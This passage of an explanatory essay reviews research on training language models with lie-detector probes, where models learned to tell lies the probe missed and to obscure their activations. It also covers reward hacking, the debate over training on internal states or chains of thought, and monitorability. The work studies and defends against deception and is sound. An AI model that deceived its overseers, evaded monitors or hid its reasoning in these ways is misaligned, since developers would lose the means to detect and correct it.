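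Preventative steering did worst in reinforcement learning, where Kaczér and colleagues found that adding a vector for an evil trait could stop a model from learning the task at all. A likely reason is that the model has to learn from its own attempts. If the vector makes nearly all of them bad, there are hardly any good ones to reward, whereas a model that imitates examples always has correct text to learn from. This is a serious limitation for Karnofsky's purposes, because he expected reinforcement learning to be the stage that produces misaligned aims.

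## Does training with a lie detector produce honesty or evasion?

Reinforcement learning is also the stage where a lie detector could do the most harm. If developers reward answers that pass the detector, a model can earn the reward by telling the truth or by telling lies that the detector misses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies when each of these happens, using a procedure called SOLiD ("Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector").

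### How SOLiD works

The experiment uses 65,000 invented conversations in which a user asks an AI assistant about information it might have a reason to hide. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The dataset includes a truthful and a deceptive reply to each question. In this example, the truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive one says everything has been normal.

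Cundy and Gleave used 5 per cent of the conversations, with correct labels, to fit a probe to the activations of a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe then screened the replies in most of the others. In the scenario they had in mind, cheap labellers judge the replies that the probe passes, and they prefer a lie to the truth because they don't recognise it. Flagged replies go to expert labellers, who do recognise lies and mark them down. A formula stood in for both groups. It gives a truthful reply a reward of 1, a lie that the probe misses 2, and a lie that it catches −1. The probability that the labellers prefer reply A to reply B is then

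e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73 per cent of the time. Cundy and Gleave put the figure for a caught lie at 5 per cent, but the formula gives 12 per cent, which is also the figure in a larger follow-up by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. (The formula does give 5 per cent for preferring a caught lie to an undetected one.)

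The researchers trained the model on these preferences in two ways. In on-policy training, they first trained a reward model, a second network that predicts which replies the labellers prefer. The language model then generated its own replies, and the reward model scored them. In off-policy training, the language model learned directly from the pairs of replies in the dataset, without generating any of its own.

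The probe affects only the labels, and it reads the activations that a reply produces in the original model, not in the model being trained. The model being trained therefore can't evade the probe by changing its own activations, only by changing what it writes. SOLiD tests whether a model can get past a probe this way. It doesn't test Karnofsky's hope that a model of about human ability couldn't disguise its activations.

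### When lying pays

Let t be the share of lies that the probe catches. If a model can't tell which of its lies will get through, a lie earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

Telling the truth earns 1, so lying earns more on average only if t, the share of lies the probe catches, is below one third. If the probe catches 80 per cent of lies, a lie earns −0.4 on average, much less than telling the truth.

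But the probe gives the same reply the same score every time, so there may be a pattern in the lies it misses. A model that has learned the pattern can tell only lies that fit it and earn a reward of 2 for each, whether the probe catches 40 or 99 per cent of the lies in the dataset. A better probe makes the pattern harder to find, but the incentive to find it remains unless the probe catches every lie.

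Random spot checks don't have this weakness, because a model can't learn which answers an expert will examine. But they make lying unprofitable only if they cover more than a third of all answers, which would be expensive. Cundy and Gleave compare the two methods on 120,000 answers, of which one in ten is a lie. A probe that catches 80 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of truthful answers would require 18,000 expert labels, including those needed to fit it. The same number of random checks would cover only 15 per cent of answers, so a lie would still earn an average reward of about 1.5. With the probe, the same amount of expert labour catches far more lies, but only while the model doesn't learn which lies the probe misses.

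### Why exploration matters

To learn which lies go undetected, a model has to try different ones and have them scored, which on-policy training allows. The model in Cundy and Gleave's experiment wrote eight answers to each question. Suppose a quarter of its answers are lies and the probe would miss a fifth of those. Then 5 per cent of its answers are undetected lies, and if the answers are independent, about a third of groups of eight contain at least one (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). If the reward model has learned to recognise this kind of lie, it scores that answer above the truthful ones beside it. Training then makes such answers more common, so the model has more of them to learn from in the next round.

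Off-policy training gives a model one truthful reply and one lie for each question, both written by other models. The model can learn that labellers often prefer lies, but not how the same lie would have scored if worded differently.

### What the models learned

When the probe caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies, on-policy training produced models that lied in more than 85 per cent of their answers. The change from mostly honest to mostly deceptive models was abrupt. Cundy and Gleave examined three of the trained models more closely, using 100 test questions:

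| Training | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

The original model lied in about 22 per cent of cases, often because its instructions said that someone was forcing it to lie. The middle row is the clearest evidence of evasion. At 57 per cent detection, a model that couldn't predict which lies the probe would miss would have received more reward for being honest. This model lied almost all the time, and the probe missed nearly all its lies.

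The evasion was incomplete, however. Many of the lies scored just below the probe's threshold and well above truthful answers. The developers could have caught these lies by lowering the threshold, though this would have caused more false alarms.

The model in the top row was honest even though an undetected lie still earned twice as much as the truth. A likely reason is that the reward model had too few examples of undetected lies to learn that they earned more. Of the 58,500 pairs used at this stage, a probe that catches 57 per cent of lies leaves about 25,000 with undetected lies, while one that catches 95 per cent leaves about 2,900. Cundy and Gleave also tried a stronger reward model, trained on the true rewards instead of the noisy preferences. With it, the models became honest only at detection rates about 15 percentage points higher. This is a problem for developers, who generally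 want reward models to be as accurate as possible, because the more accurate one was better at predicting which lies would succeed.

Off-policy training produced deception rates below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates, and deception rose gradually as the probe got worse. The models seem to have learned the labellers' overall preference for lies without learning which lies the probe would miss. A deception rate just under 25 per cent is no improvement on the original model's 22 per cent, but at about 90 per cent detection the rate stayed below 10 per cent.

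### The pull of the starting model

The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. In on-policy training the model maximises

R − βD,

where R is the reward model's score, D measures how far the model's answers have moved statistically from those of a reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference was a copy of the same model after a short round of training on the preferred replies. With a probe that caught about 70 per cent of lies, a weak penalty (β below 0.05) gave models in which about 90 per cent of answers were undetected lies. As the researchers strengthened the penalty, deception fell towards zero. With a probe that caught about 90 per cent, the penalty made much less difference.

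If training finds the best possible policy, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability in the reference model multiplied by e^(R/β). Suppose the reference model gives 1,000 truthful answers for every lie that the probe would miss, and the reward model scores that lie 1 point higher than a truthful answer. With β = 1, the trained model tells fewer than three such lies per 1,000 truthful answers. With β = 0.1, Cundy and Gleave's usual setting, the odds of lying rise by a factor of about 22,000 (e¹⁰), and lies outnumber truthful answers by 22 to 1.

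If β is still 0.1 but the reward model has learned only half of the difference between the scores, the factor falls to e⁵, or about 148, and only 13 per cent of answers are lies. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore turn a mostly honest model into one that nearly always lies. This may help explain why the change was so abrupt. Cundy and Gleave thought the reward model's accuracy alone was unlikely to account for it.

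A weak penalty also made evasion easier to notice. With the weakest penalty, the model's answers all followed one stilted template with a few details filled in, and a person reading several of them would probably have become suspicious. With the usual penalty, the answers were varied and fluent.

### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave saw no clear trend with size among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. A trend in either direction was plausible, because probes tend to work better on larger models, but larger reward models need fewer examples to learn what a probe misses. In July 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues, also at FAR.AI, published a much larger test on five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights and six of Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They adjusted the KL penalty during on-policy training so that every model could move about equally far from its reference model.

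The main measure was undetected deception, the share of all answers that were lies and that a fixed version of the probe failed to flag. When the probe caught 99 per cent of lies during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34 per cent in the smallest Llama model to 14 per cent in the largest. The downward trend was clear for Llama when the probe caught at least 80 per cent of lies. At lower detection rates, the trend was only marginally significant and depended on a single run of the largest model. Results for Qwen were similar but noisier, with no significant trend at detection rates of 70 per cent or less.

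These results are encouraging because the method did not fail more often as models grew, which would have made it of little use. But 14 per cent of answers were still undetected lies. That figure is also rough, because GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was used to classify answers as deceptive. Its labels matched human labels in 86 per cent of cases, so its errors could be as large as the rate it was measuring. The comparison between model sizes is more reliable than the rate itself, provided GPT-4o makes similar errors on models of every size.

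When the probe caught 80 per cent of lies or fewer, the larger reward models had a stronger preference for undetected lies, as Hollinsworth and colleagues had feared. This didn't make the final models less honest, because the larger reference models lied less to begin with. A statistical analysis found that the reward model's preference for undetected lies and the reference model's own dishonesty had effects of comparable size in 12 of 14 sets of experiments. These are correlations, but they suggest that results improved with scale partly because the larger models started out more honest. A developer worried that a large model is already deceptive can't count on it starting out honest.

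### Training without the experts

Even with a probe to choose the cases, SOLiD uses a lot of expert labour. In a typical version of the original experiment, with 80 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms, the probe would send 48,600 replies to experts. A variant called SOLiD-Defer sends none to experts and instead gives every flagged reply a reward of −1, whether or not it is a lie. Developers then need experts only to label the examples used to fit the probe.

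Removing the experts from fine-tuning caused no statistically significant increase in deception. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, both versions ended with roughly 10 to 20 per cent undetected deception when the probe caught at least 90 per cent of lies. At lower detection rates, the results were noisy.

The obvious risk in SOLiD-Defer is that it punishes honest answers. If the probe wrongly flags a share f of truthful answers, the truth earns 1 − 2f on average. For a model that can't predict the probe, lying then pays when

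t < (1 + 2f)/3.

With 1 per cent false alarms, the threshold is about 34 per cent, almost the same as before. With 50 per cent false alarms, it rises to 67 per cent. A probe that catches 99 per cent of lies is still well above that, which fits Hollinsworth and colleagues' finding that SOLiD-Defer did no worse than the version with experts even when a poorly matched probe flagged about half of all truthful answers. In Cundy and Gleave's earlier trial of the variant, however, deception rose again at detection rates above 90 per cent, where false alarms became common. They suggested that the false alarms might have taught the reward model more about how the probe worked, but called the result preliminary.

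### When the detector meets unfamiliar data

False alarms were rare when the probe and the model in training used the same kind of data. At 90 per cent detection, the probe wrongly flagged fewer than 3 per cent of truthful replies for every model with more than 1 billion weights. The rate rose sharply when the data differed. Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted a probe to replies written by other companies' models, then used it on replies written by the model being trained. For the 8-billion-weight Llama, it flagged more than half of the truthful replies at high detection rates. Probes fitted to MASK, a different collection of honesty tests, flagged more than 30 per cent of truthful replies from Qwen models at 90 per cent detection.

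Undetected deception stayed close to its usual level with the MASK probes, particularly in larger models, so the immediate problem was the work of reviewing false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are lies and the probe catches 90 of them. If it also flags 3 per cent of the honest answers, experts review 387 answers to find those 90 lies, and if it flags 30 per cent, they review 3,060.

A developer would also find it hard to know how well the probe was working, because measuring its detection rate on new data requires a sample in which someone has already identified the lies. If the probe detected 90 per cent of lies in old data but only 60 per cent in the new data, on-policy training could produce mostly deceptive models, as in the first experiment, while the developer still believed the probe was good enough.

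### What the simulation leaves out

The labellers in both studies follow a fixed rule. Real labellers would notice some lies without help, miss some even with it, and care about things other than honesty. Every comparison sets a truthful reply against a deceptive one, whereas in ordinary preference data, two honest replies often differ in how useful they are, or the deceptive reply contains much better work than the honest one. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that their dataset has no measure of quality, so the studies can't show whether the probe's penalty would still be large enough to deter lying if lying also made a model look more competent.

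Cundy and Gleave also define lies narrowly, counting a reply as deceptive only if the conversation directly contradicts it. This makes the results easy to check, but anyone who can read the whole conversation could catch such a lie without a probe. Probes would be more useful when a model hides something that appears nowhere in the text, such as a known flaw in its own work, but neither study covers that. Omissions are harder to classify. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' examples, an activist asks an assistant how plans for a protest are going. The assistant knows that her personal data have leaked to the company she is protesting against, but it talks about other risks and doesn't mention the leak. The study treats this as deception, although nothing in the reply directly contradicts the facts.

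The models in SOLiD had no hidden aim. They lied because the labels rewarded lying, so SOLiD is a reasonable test of how training can teach deception. It is less informative about a model that already has its own reasons to lie. Such a model might lie only a few times, on questions that matter to its aim, and a detection rate averaged over thousands of ordinary lies would hardly reflect those cases.

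### Rewards taken directly from a probe

SOLiD places a set of labels and a reward model between the probe and the language model. Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, instead used probe readings directly as the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, its researchers tried to reduce hallucinations, or false claims presented as fact, in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT.

The researchers collected the model's long answers to factual questions and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check the claims by searching the web. They then fitted probes to predict its verdicts. During training, one pair of probes flagged doubtful claims, and the model could stand by each flagged claim, retract it or correct it. Another pair graded the retractions and corrections, and these grades were the main part of the reward. As in SOLiD, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the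 original model. The model also had to write clearly and stay on topic to earn a high reward.

Goodfire reports that the complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model, but the trained model produced only 10 per cent fewer when it answered without help. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into an answer as the model wrote it, which also led it to make fewer mistakes later in the same answer. The remaining 13 points came from the corrected claims themselves. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the untrained model hallucinated about 31 per cent less. The trained model made about as many factual claims as before, so it didn't improve simply by saying less. But Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final scores, so the scores wouldn't show whether the model had learned to make false claims that Gemini tends to accept.

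The probes that graded corrections still worked after training. The researchers used them to choose the best of 32 attempted corrections, once from the original model's activations and once from the trained model's. The success rates were almost identical, though the comparison used only one training run. In a post about *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire concludes that the model's behaviour was far easier to change than its representations. The experiment is a weak test of that, because the reward came from a frozen copy, so changes to the model's own activations would not have increased it. The model could still have learned wording that fooled the copy, but there is no sign that this happened on a large scale. Goodfire calls the result a first data point, and *Features as Rewards* says that more training might change it.

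A frozen copy doesn't guarantee this outcome. SOLiD's probe also read a frozen model, and the most deceptive models in that work got past the probe with words alone. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a small student project at Stanford, reports an even clearer failure. The project used a model with only half a billion weights on an arithmetic puzzle that involves combining three or four given numbers to reach a target. A simple program can check every answer. The probe for correct solutions had an AUROC of 0.98, and using it to choose the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9 to 67.0 per cent.

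The same probe failed badly as a reward. When the model was rewarded only for the probe's reading, its average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell from 57 to 32 per cent. In a run that began from a less trained model, accuracy on new puzzles fell from 29 to 7 per cent. The probe had learned to associate correct answers with an orderly, confident style of reasoning, because the two usually went together in the examples used to fit it. By the end of the second run, every answer had that style, so it no longer indicated whether an answer was right.

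Yeung and Ramaswamy prevented the collapse by multiplying the probe's reading by the checking program's score. A wrong answer could then earn at most a tenth of the maximum reward, however high the probe's reading. Final accuracy was slightly higher than with the program's score alone, but the difference could be due to chance. This fix requires checking every answer, and a developer who could do that for honesty would have little need for a lie detector.

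### Conditions for honesty

| Experiment | What a false answer earned if it fooled the probe | Independent check on truth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLiD, on-policy, 57% detection | Twice as much as the truth | Experts, for flagged answers only | 93% lies |
| SOLiD, on-policy, 95% detection | Twice as much as the truth | Experts, for flagged answers only | 8% lies |
| *Features as Rewards* | About as much as a true correction | None during training | Fewer hallucinations |
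| Stanford, probe alone | As much as a correct answer | None | Accuracy collapsed |
| Stanford, probe and checking program | At most a tenth of the maximum | Every answer | No collapse |

The reward for fooling the probe was about the same in Goodfire's experiment as in the Stanford runs that failed, so it can't alone explain why their results differed. Goodfire used a much larger model, added requirements for clarity and relevance, and kept the original copy of the model throughout. The Stanford students regularly replaced their copy with the latest version of the model, so changes in its activations could also affect the reward, and they used a very weak KL penalty. Finding out which of these differences mattered most would require changing them one at a time. The examples used to fit the probe probably mattered too. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest fitting probes to answers rewritten in the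 same neutral prose, but didn't try it.

Cundy and Gleave recommend using SOLiD with a probe that catches more than 90 per cent of lies, off-policy training, strong regularisation towards an honest reference model, and a separate monitor that is not used for labelling. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite similar evidence from Taufeeque and colleagues, who used deception probes directly in the reward. Their models could learn to evade the probes, but a strong enough KL penalty or a high enough weight on the probe's output prevented this.

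Several of these conditions conflict with how companies train their leading models. On-policy training usually gives better results than off-policy training, and developers of reasoning models have been using weaker KL penalties. A detection rate above 90 per cent is also hard to reach outside a dataset like this one. With a limit on false alarms, the probes in *AgentDecept* caught just over half of the records containing falsification, close to the detection rate at which SOLiD produced a model that nearly always lied. Developers could raise the detection rate somewhat by tolerating more false alarms in training than in everyday monitoring, since a false alarm in SOLiD only takes up an expert's time.

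Starting with an honest reference model may be the hardest condition to meet. If earlier training has produced a deceptive model, a KL penalty helps preserve the deception. Both SOLiD studies began with chat models that other developers had trained to be honest. Karnofsky, by contrast, proposed training on internal states for cases where developers don't know whether their starting model is honest.

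## Should developers train on internal states or keep them for testing?

A developer that trains a model with a lie detector still has to find out whether the training worked. The same detector can't show this, because the model may have learned to evade it. A detector that wasn't used in training could give independent evidence, so some researchers conclude that developers should use internal states only for testing.

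### The case for testing only

Karnofsky leaned towards testing in 2022, when he wrote that reading internal states might be "of limited use for training, but much more use for testing". If nobody has ever penalised a model for its internal states, training hasn't pushed it to disguise them, and reading them will probably reveal any problems. He made an exception for a model capable enough to foresee the test and adjust its internal states in advance.

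In 2023 Karnofsky put training on internal states on his list of countermeasures anyway, perhaps because the list assumes a careless world. A test helps only if somebody acts on a bad result, whereas training on internal states could help even a company that would ignore a warning. In *Success without dignity*, he notes that tools for reading models could demonstrate danger and lead to safety standards, but that this would take more "dignity" than he was assuming.

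Yudkowsky objected in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the process that produced it or on what they learn by analysing that process. He argued that they need the analysis to discover when the model is misbehaving.

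*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* compares this danger with natural selection. Suppose each round of ordinary training gives a model ten new bad habits, and a detector can find eight of them. If the developers use the detector only for testing, after ten rounds the model has 100 bad habits and the detector finds 80. If they instead train away the eight it finds each round, the model has only 20, but the detector finds none of them, so the developers get no warning.

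As a compromise, the post suggests that developers run their safety tests on the model before any training on internal states, and trust the later version no more than the earlier one. This keeps the warnings, but it doesn't test the model that people will use.

### How much the training has to achieve

Some arithmetic shows when each use of a detector is better. Suppose a share m of training runs would produce a misaligned model. Used only as a test, the detector catches a share c of those models, and the developer discards them. If the developer trains on the detector instead, the share of misaligned models falls to m′, but the detector then catches only c′ of them. Ignoring false alarms, a model that passes is less likely to be misaligned under the second plan if

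m′(1 − c′)/(1 − m′) < m(1 − c)/(1 − m).

With m at 20 per cent, some illustrative cases are:

| Detector catches, if kept for testing | Detector catches, after training on it | Training must cut misaligned models from 20% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 60% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 0% | 16.7% |

If the detector is good and training ruins it, training has to prevent about three quarters of misalignment to be worthwhile, but if the detector is weak, preventing a sixth is enough. A second detector that stays out of training lowers the risk under both plans, but doesn't change which plan is better unless training on the first detector also damages the second. The calculation leaves out the cost of discarding models, which counts in favour of training. Nobody has measured these quantities for models with hidden aims, so people can reasonably disagree about which row is closest to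 the truth.

### The case for training on internal states

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks the third row may be realistic. He wrote in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026) that he didn't trust any existing lie detector, and that nobody had yet established whether reading internal states was useful as a final test. He hopes it will be, but doesn't want researchers to give up a promising training method to protect a test that may not work.

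Nanda also thinks the rule singles out internal states unfairly. All training rewards some measurable substitute for what developers want, and a model can exploit a substitute based on its outputs too. Some goals may be easier to specify through internal states, such as getting a model to behave well for the right reasons and not only because it recognises that someone is watching. He wants experiments to find out whether companies should train their leading models this way, and doesn't claim that they already should.

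Some of those experiments exist, and *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 post by a researcher at the research group Aether, reviews them. It relies most on *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, who put a probe's reading p into the reward. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, the update to the weights follows

E[(R(x, y) − λp) ∇ log π(y|x)],

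where E is an average over the model's attempts, π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to attempt y on task x, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The probe's reading appears only inside the number that multiplies the gradient. Training can therefore make a flagged attempt rarer, but it doesn't calculate how to produce the same attempt with more innocent activations.

Evasion is still possible, because the model can learn to write things that the probe misses, and its activations can shift as a side effect. But in Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, a strong KL penalty and heavy weight on the probe prevented evasion without reducing the models' ability. The resulting honest models passed all the tests for their programming tasks as often as models trained with no incentive to cheat.

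In another experiment the post describes, ariaw and colleagues trained a model on programming puzzles and gave it access to the function that graded it. A penalty from a probe that was only about 80 per cent accurate eliminated cheating, and worked better than a penalty from a monitor that had access to the true answer but whose accuracy the researchers had deliberately reduced to 90 per cent. However, a minority of runs showed signs of evasion.

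When Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for writing harmful text that a probe failed to flag, the models learned to evade the probe. About 30 per cent of the effect remained when the researchers ran identical text through the original and trained models, so training had changed the models' activations as well as their wording. Probes that combined readings from across the text were harder to evade than those that judged each fragment separately.

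The difference fits Nanda's view that an intervention only has to be harder for a model to defeat than the honest alternative is to learn. The models that solved programming puzzles had an honest way to earn a high reward, but Gupta and Jenner's models didn't. Developers can't assume that real tasks always offer an honest way to succeed. The OpenAI agents that looked for ways to cheat in July 2026 had been given impossible tasks. The July post leaves open whether penalties from probes would lead models to disguise their activations on tasks where honest success is rare.

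### Changing what the training can reach

Other proposals try to keep the training signal from acting on whatever the detector reads. Steven Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about the straightforward version of training on internal states in language models. But in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he argues that the human brain does something similar without the same failure. People feel good or bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is happy or suffering, so something in the brain must read the belief and turn it into a reward.

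Byrnes thinks this works because the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately. The reward changes what a person wants, while beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong. A reward based on a belief therefore doesn't directly push the belief to become undetectable. A language model has no such division. One reader suggested creating it by applying the reward's updates only to weights responsible for desires, but nobody knows whether such weights exist or whether a model built to have them would perform well. Byrnes later added that even with the division, a deceptive plan that happened not to trigger the detector would earn a reward and become more common.

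Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes controlling what a model learns from each training example. For example, a model trained on arithmetic solutions written in pirate talk learns both the arithmetic and the pirate talk. Goodfire's tools split the gradient into parts labeled in ordinary language, so a developer, or another AI system following written principles, could keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate talk.

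According to Goodfire, subtracting the pirate part fails because the data still reward the behavior, so the model learns another way to express it. This is a reason for caution about methods such as CAFT, which block a direction chosen in advance. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid the problem, and calls the general principle "not fighting backprop", after the procedure that computes gradients. Its main example so far is the work on false claims in *Features as Rewards*. The approach also depends on the labels, because developers can't reject an unwanted lesson that the tools fail to identify.

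### Can developers hold a detector back?

Both sides agree that developers need some evidence that they haven't used in training. The July post accepts training on internal states only if developers can still check the result with measures that don't resemble the ones used in training. The two sides disagree about whether such measures exist.

One reader of Nanda's post thought developers who train on activations would run out of ways to check their models. The reader's reasoning was that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and can check activations if the chain of thought becomes unreliable, but has nothing left to check after training on activations. Nanda replied that there is more than one way to read internal states. If a simple probe stops working, a more complex one may still work, and so may an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer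 questions about another model's activations in plain language.

Goodfire suggests training with tools that need little computation, because they have to run constantly, and saving those that need much more for one thorough examination before release. But it admits that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be of one another. It calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them in training a leading model.

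A developer could hold back several detectors and gain little if they are too similar. Training against one may damage the others, or they may all miss the same misbehaviour from the start. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* says that Aether is studying how closely different monitors are related, so for now a developer has to guess how independent its detectors are.

Holding a detector back from training also doesn't guarantee that it stays accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues' general deception probes became unreliable after models were trained, without the probes, on a programming task where cheating earned the most reward. The models had apparently come to represent cheating as honest. The share of answers in which they called the cheating acceptable rose from between 10 and 40 per cent to between 45 and 65 per cent. Adding a probe penalty to the training didn't make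 the change in activations any larger.

This weakens the case for testing only, since ordinary training can spoil a detector even when developers keep it out of that training. Developers could notice the failure by fitting a new probe after training, which identified the cheating perfectly when fitted to examples from the same task. But the researchers could fit that probe because they had designed the task and knew which answers were cheating. A developer looking for an unknown aim has no such examples, so it might not discover that its held-back probe had failed.

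Refitting a probe during training is more controversial. Nanda thinks a developer that trains against a fixed probe can probably fit a new one afterwards, but that refitting the probe every 100 steps may produce a model that no probe can read. One reader objected that if a new probe can follow the first shifts in a model's activations, new probes can probably follow later shifts too. Nanda answered that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on the model to become unreadable. He still expected refitting to make the training more effective, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that it made little difference to honesty.

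Mowshowitz sees a danger even in using a detector only for tests, because developers who change anything about the model in response to the results are selecting for models that pass. That is true, but testing can involve far less selection than training. Choosing one of ten finished models uses at most about 3.3 bits of information from the detector (log₂ 10), while pass-or-fail readings on 50,000 training answers can supply up to 50,000 bits. A rule strict enough to forbid choosing among finished models would make testing pointless, because developers could never act on the results.

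### The written chain of thought

The same dispute arises over the chain of thought, which is text rather than activations. Developers generally don't grade this text directly when they train reasoning models on their final answers, so it can contain an intention that the answer conceals. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising bad reasoning can hide it without stopping most of the misbehaviour. OpenAI therefore recommended against applying strong training pressure directly to the reasoning of leading models.

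*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that training on a probe is less risky than training on the chain of thought. If reasoning moves out of the text and into the activations, a monitor that reads only text can't recover it, but if a model evades one probe, researchers can fit new ones to other data or layers. People can also read the chain of thought directly, whereas they need tools to interpret activations. Penalizing a model with a probe does change what it writes, but in the cases studied so far, a person reading the chain of thought could easily spot the evasion.

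A reader of the post drew the more permissive conclusion that if training on the chain of thought leaves probes intact, a developer could train on it and rely on probes instead, as long as it kept at least one reliable method out of training. That seems like a bad trade while probes remain less reliable than a readable chain of thought.

The chain of thought won't stay useful for monitoring indefinitely, even if developers don't train on it. Hubinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, warned that a sufficiently capable deceptive model can keep its deception out of its written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is already less revealing than its predecessor's, so a monitor that worked on the older model may miss more on the newer one.

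### What developers do and sell

In February 2026, Nanda described the usual practice as training freely on behaviour, avoiding training on the chain of thought, and not bothering to train on activations. When OpenAI made its recommendation in 2025, Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI risk, remarked that Anthropic had said it followed the same policy. A reader of Nanda's post criticised both companies, saying that Anthropic had originally trained against the chain of thought and that OpenAI still shapes it through deliberative alignment without showing that this leaves the reasoning honest.

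Companies also have commercial reasons to shape the chain of thought. Mowshowitz points out that shorter reasoning costs less and that users like to see the reasoning. A company that displays it has to make it presentable, which can teach a model to leave out what a monitor needs. When the original isn't suitable to show, he suggests hiding it and giving users a summary.

Developers can at least measure how much of their ability to monitor models they are losing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, and studied how this changes with more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak of OpenAI recommends using such measurements in decisions about training and release. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google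 DeepMind have begun to discuss monitorability in their system cards. He worries most that developers will adopt designs in which models reason in activations instead of text, which would end this kind of monitoring regardless of the rules on training.

Nanda expected that companies wouldn't train on activations soon unless the gains were large, because training systems for leading models are complicated and expensive to disrupt. One reader estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days' work at most, and Nanda agreed that this version would be only "fairly annoying". If that is right, engineering difficulty won't hold companies back for long once they see a benefit.

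This is why critics distinguish between research and commercial use. Some objected to Goodfire because they believed it planned to sell such methods to the leading AI companies, and one couldn't see how else its investors expected to earn more than $1.2 billion. Nanda doubted this was Goodfire's main plan because, he said, it had only about five possible customers and each could reproduce the work itself. He thought companies that adapt open models would be a better market. In July 2026, Goodfire announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, and demonstrated it by reproducing the method from *Features as Rewards*.

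One critic expects AI companies to adopt any useful technique unless somebody has already shown that it teaches models to hide misbehaviour, and calls this an inverted burden of proof. Nanda replied that other researchers could easily test for such effects, and that he would probably assign someone to do it. Outside researchers can test a published method, as the experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues show, but testing is harder when a company applies the method to its own model and data, because outsiders can't fit new probes to a model whose activations they can't see.

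## Do the three measures protect more together than apart?

A developer that doesn't fully trust any of its detectors can still hope that a misaligned model won't get past all of its defences at once. Karnofsky similarly suggests on Cold Takes that the right checks and balances could protect people even if none of the AI systems involved would be safe on its own. In the analogy of the eight-year-old heir, the job candidates criticise one another, and the child only has to verify basic facts. How much a combination protects depends on whether the measures make one another more effective, and on how often the same problem causes several of them to fail.

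### How one measure can strengthen another

Red-teaming lets AI watchdogs make accusations that people can easily check. A person may be unable to judge a watchdog's argument that a model is deceptive, but if the watchdog produces an input on which the model deletes a log and denies it, the person can run that input and see what the model does. A watchdog can also use what Anthropic calls "abstractive red-teaming", which searches for categories of user request, stated in ordinary language, that reliably make a model act out of character. Training on a category may have a wider effect than training on a list of failures, because the category covers many prompts that nobody on the red team wrote.

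Watchdogs that can read activations have evidence that behaviour alone doesn't provide. Karnofsky thought that if there were no progress in reading models, almost every other measure would be weaker, because AI critics would have to argue about one another from behaviour and incentives alone. Red-teaming also helps with reading models. A lie detector needs examples in which the developers know the model is lying, and each deception a red team confirms provides one. The developers should record the activations and look for the cause before they train the behaviour away, because they may not be able to reproduce it afterwards. They can then audit the new model with methods that weren't used in the training.

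Combining measures can also make deception less rewarding. Suppose that in training an undetected deception earns 1 more unit of reward than honest work. If one measure detects 20 per cent of deceptions, deception loses on average only if the penalty for a detected one is more than 4. Three such measures with independent errors detect 49 per cent, so the penalty need only be just over 1. Karnofsky therefore thought that even a small increase in the chance of detection could make deception much less rewarding, and that checks and balances wouldn't need to be airtight.

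Eli Lifland and Charlotte Siegmann examined his proposal in detail and were not convinced. Developers have to set the penalty without knowing the detection rate, and they may overestimate it for the deceptions they are worst at noticing. If they think they detect half of some kind of deception, a penalty of 2 looks ample. If they really detect 5 per cent, that deception still gains 0.85 points on average, and the penalty would have to exceed 19 to deter it. A penalty of 20 would be enough, but if the developers also wrongly punish 5 per cent of honest work, honest work loses 1 point on average, and the model may learn to avoid difficult tasks. Adding measures increases false alarms as well as detections. The calculation also assumes that the model cares about the reward, which a model with some other aim may not.

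### What could defeat several measures at once

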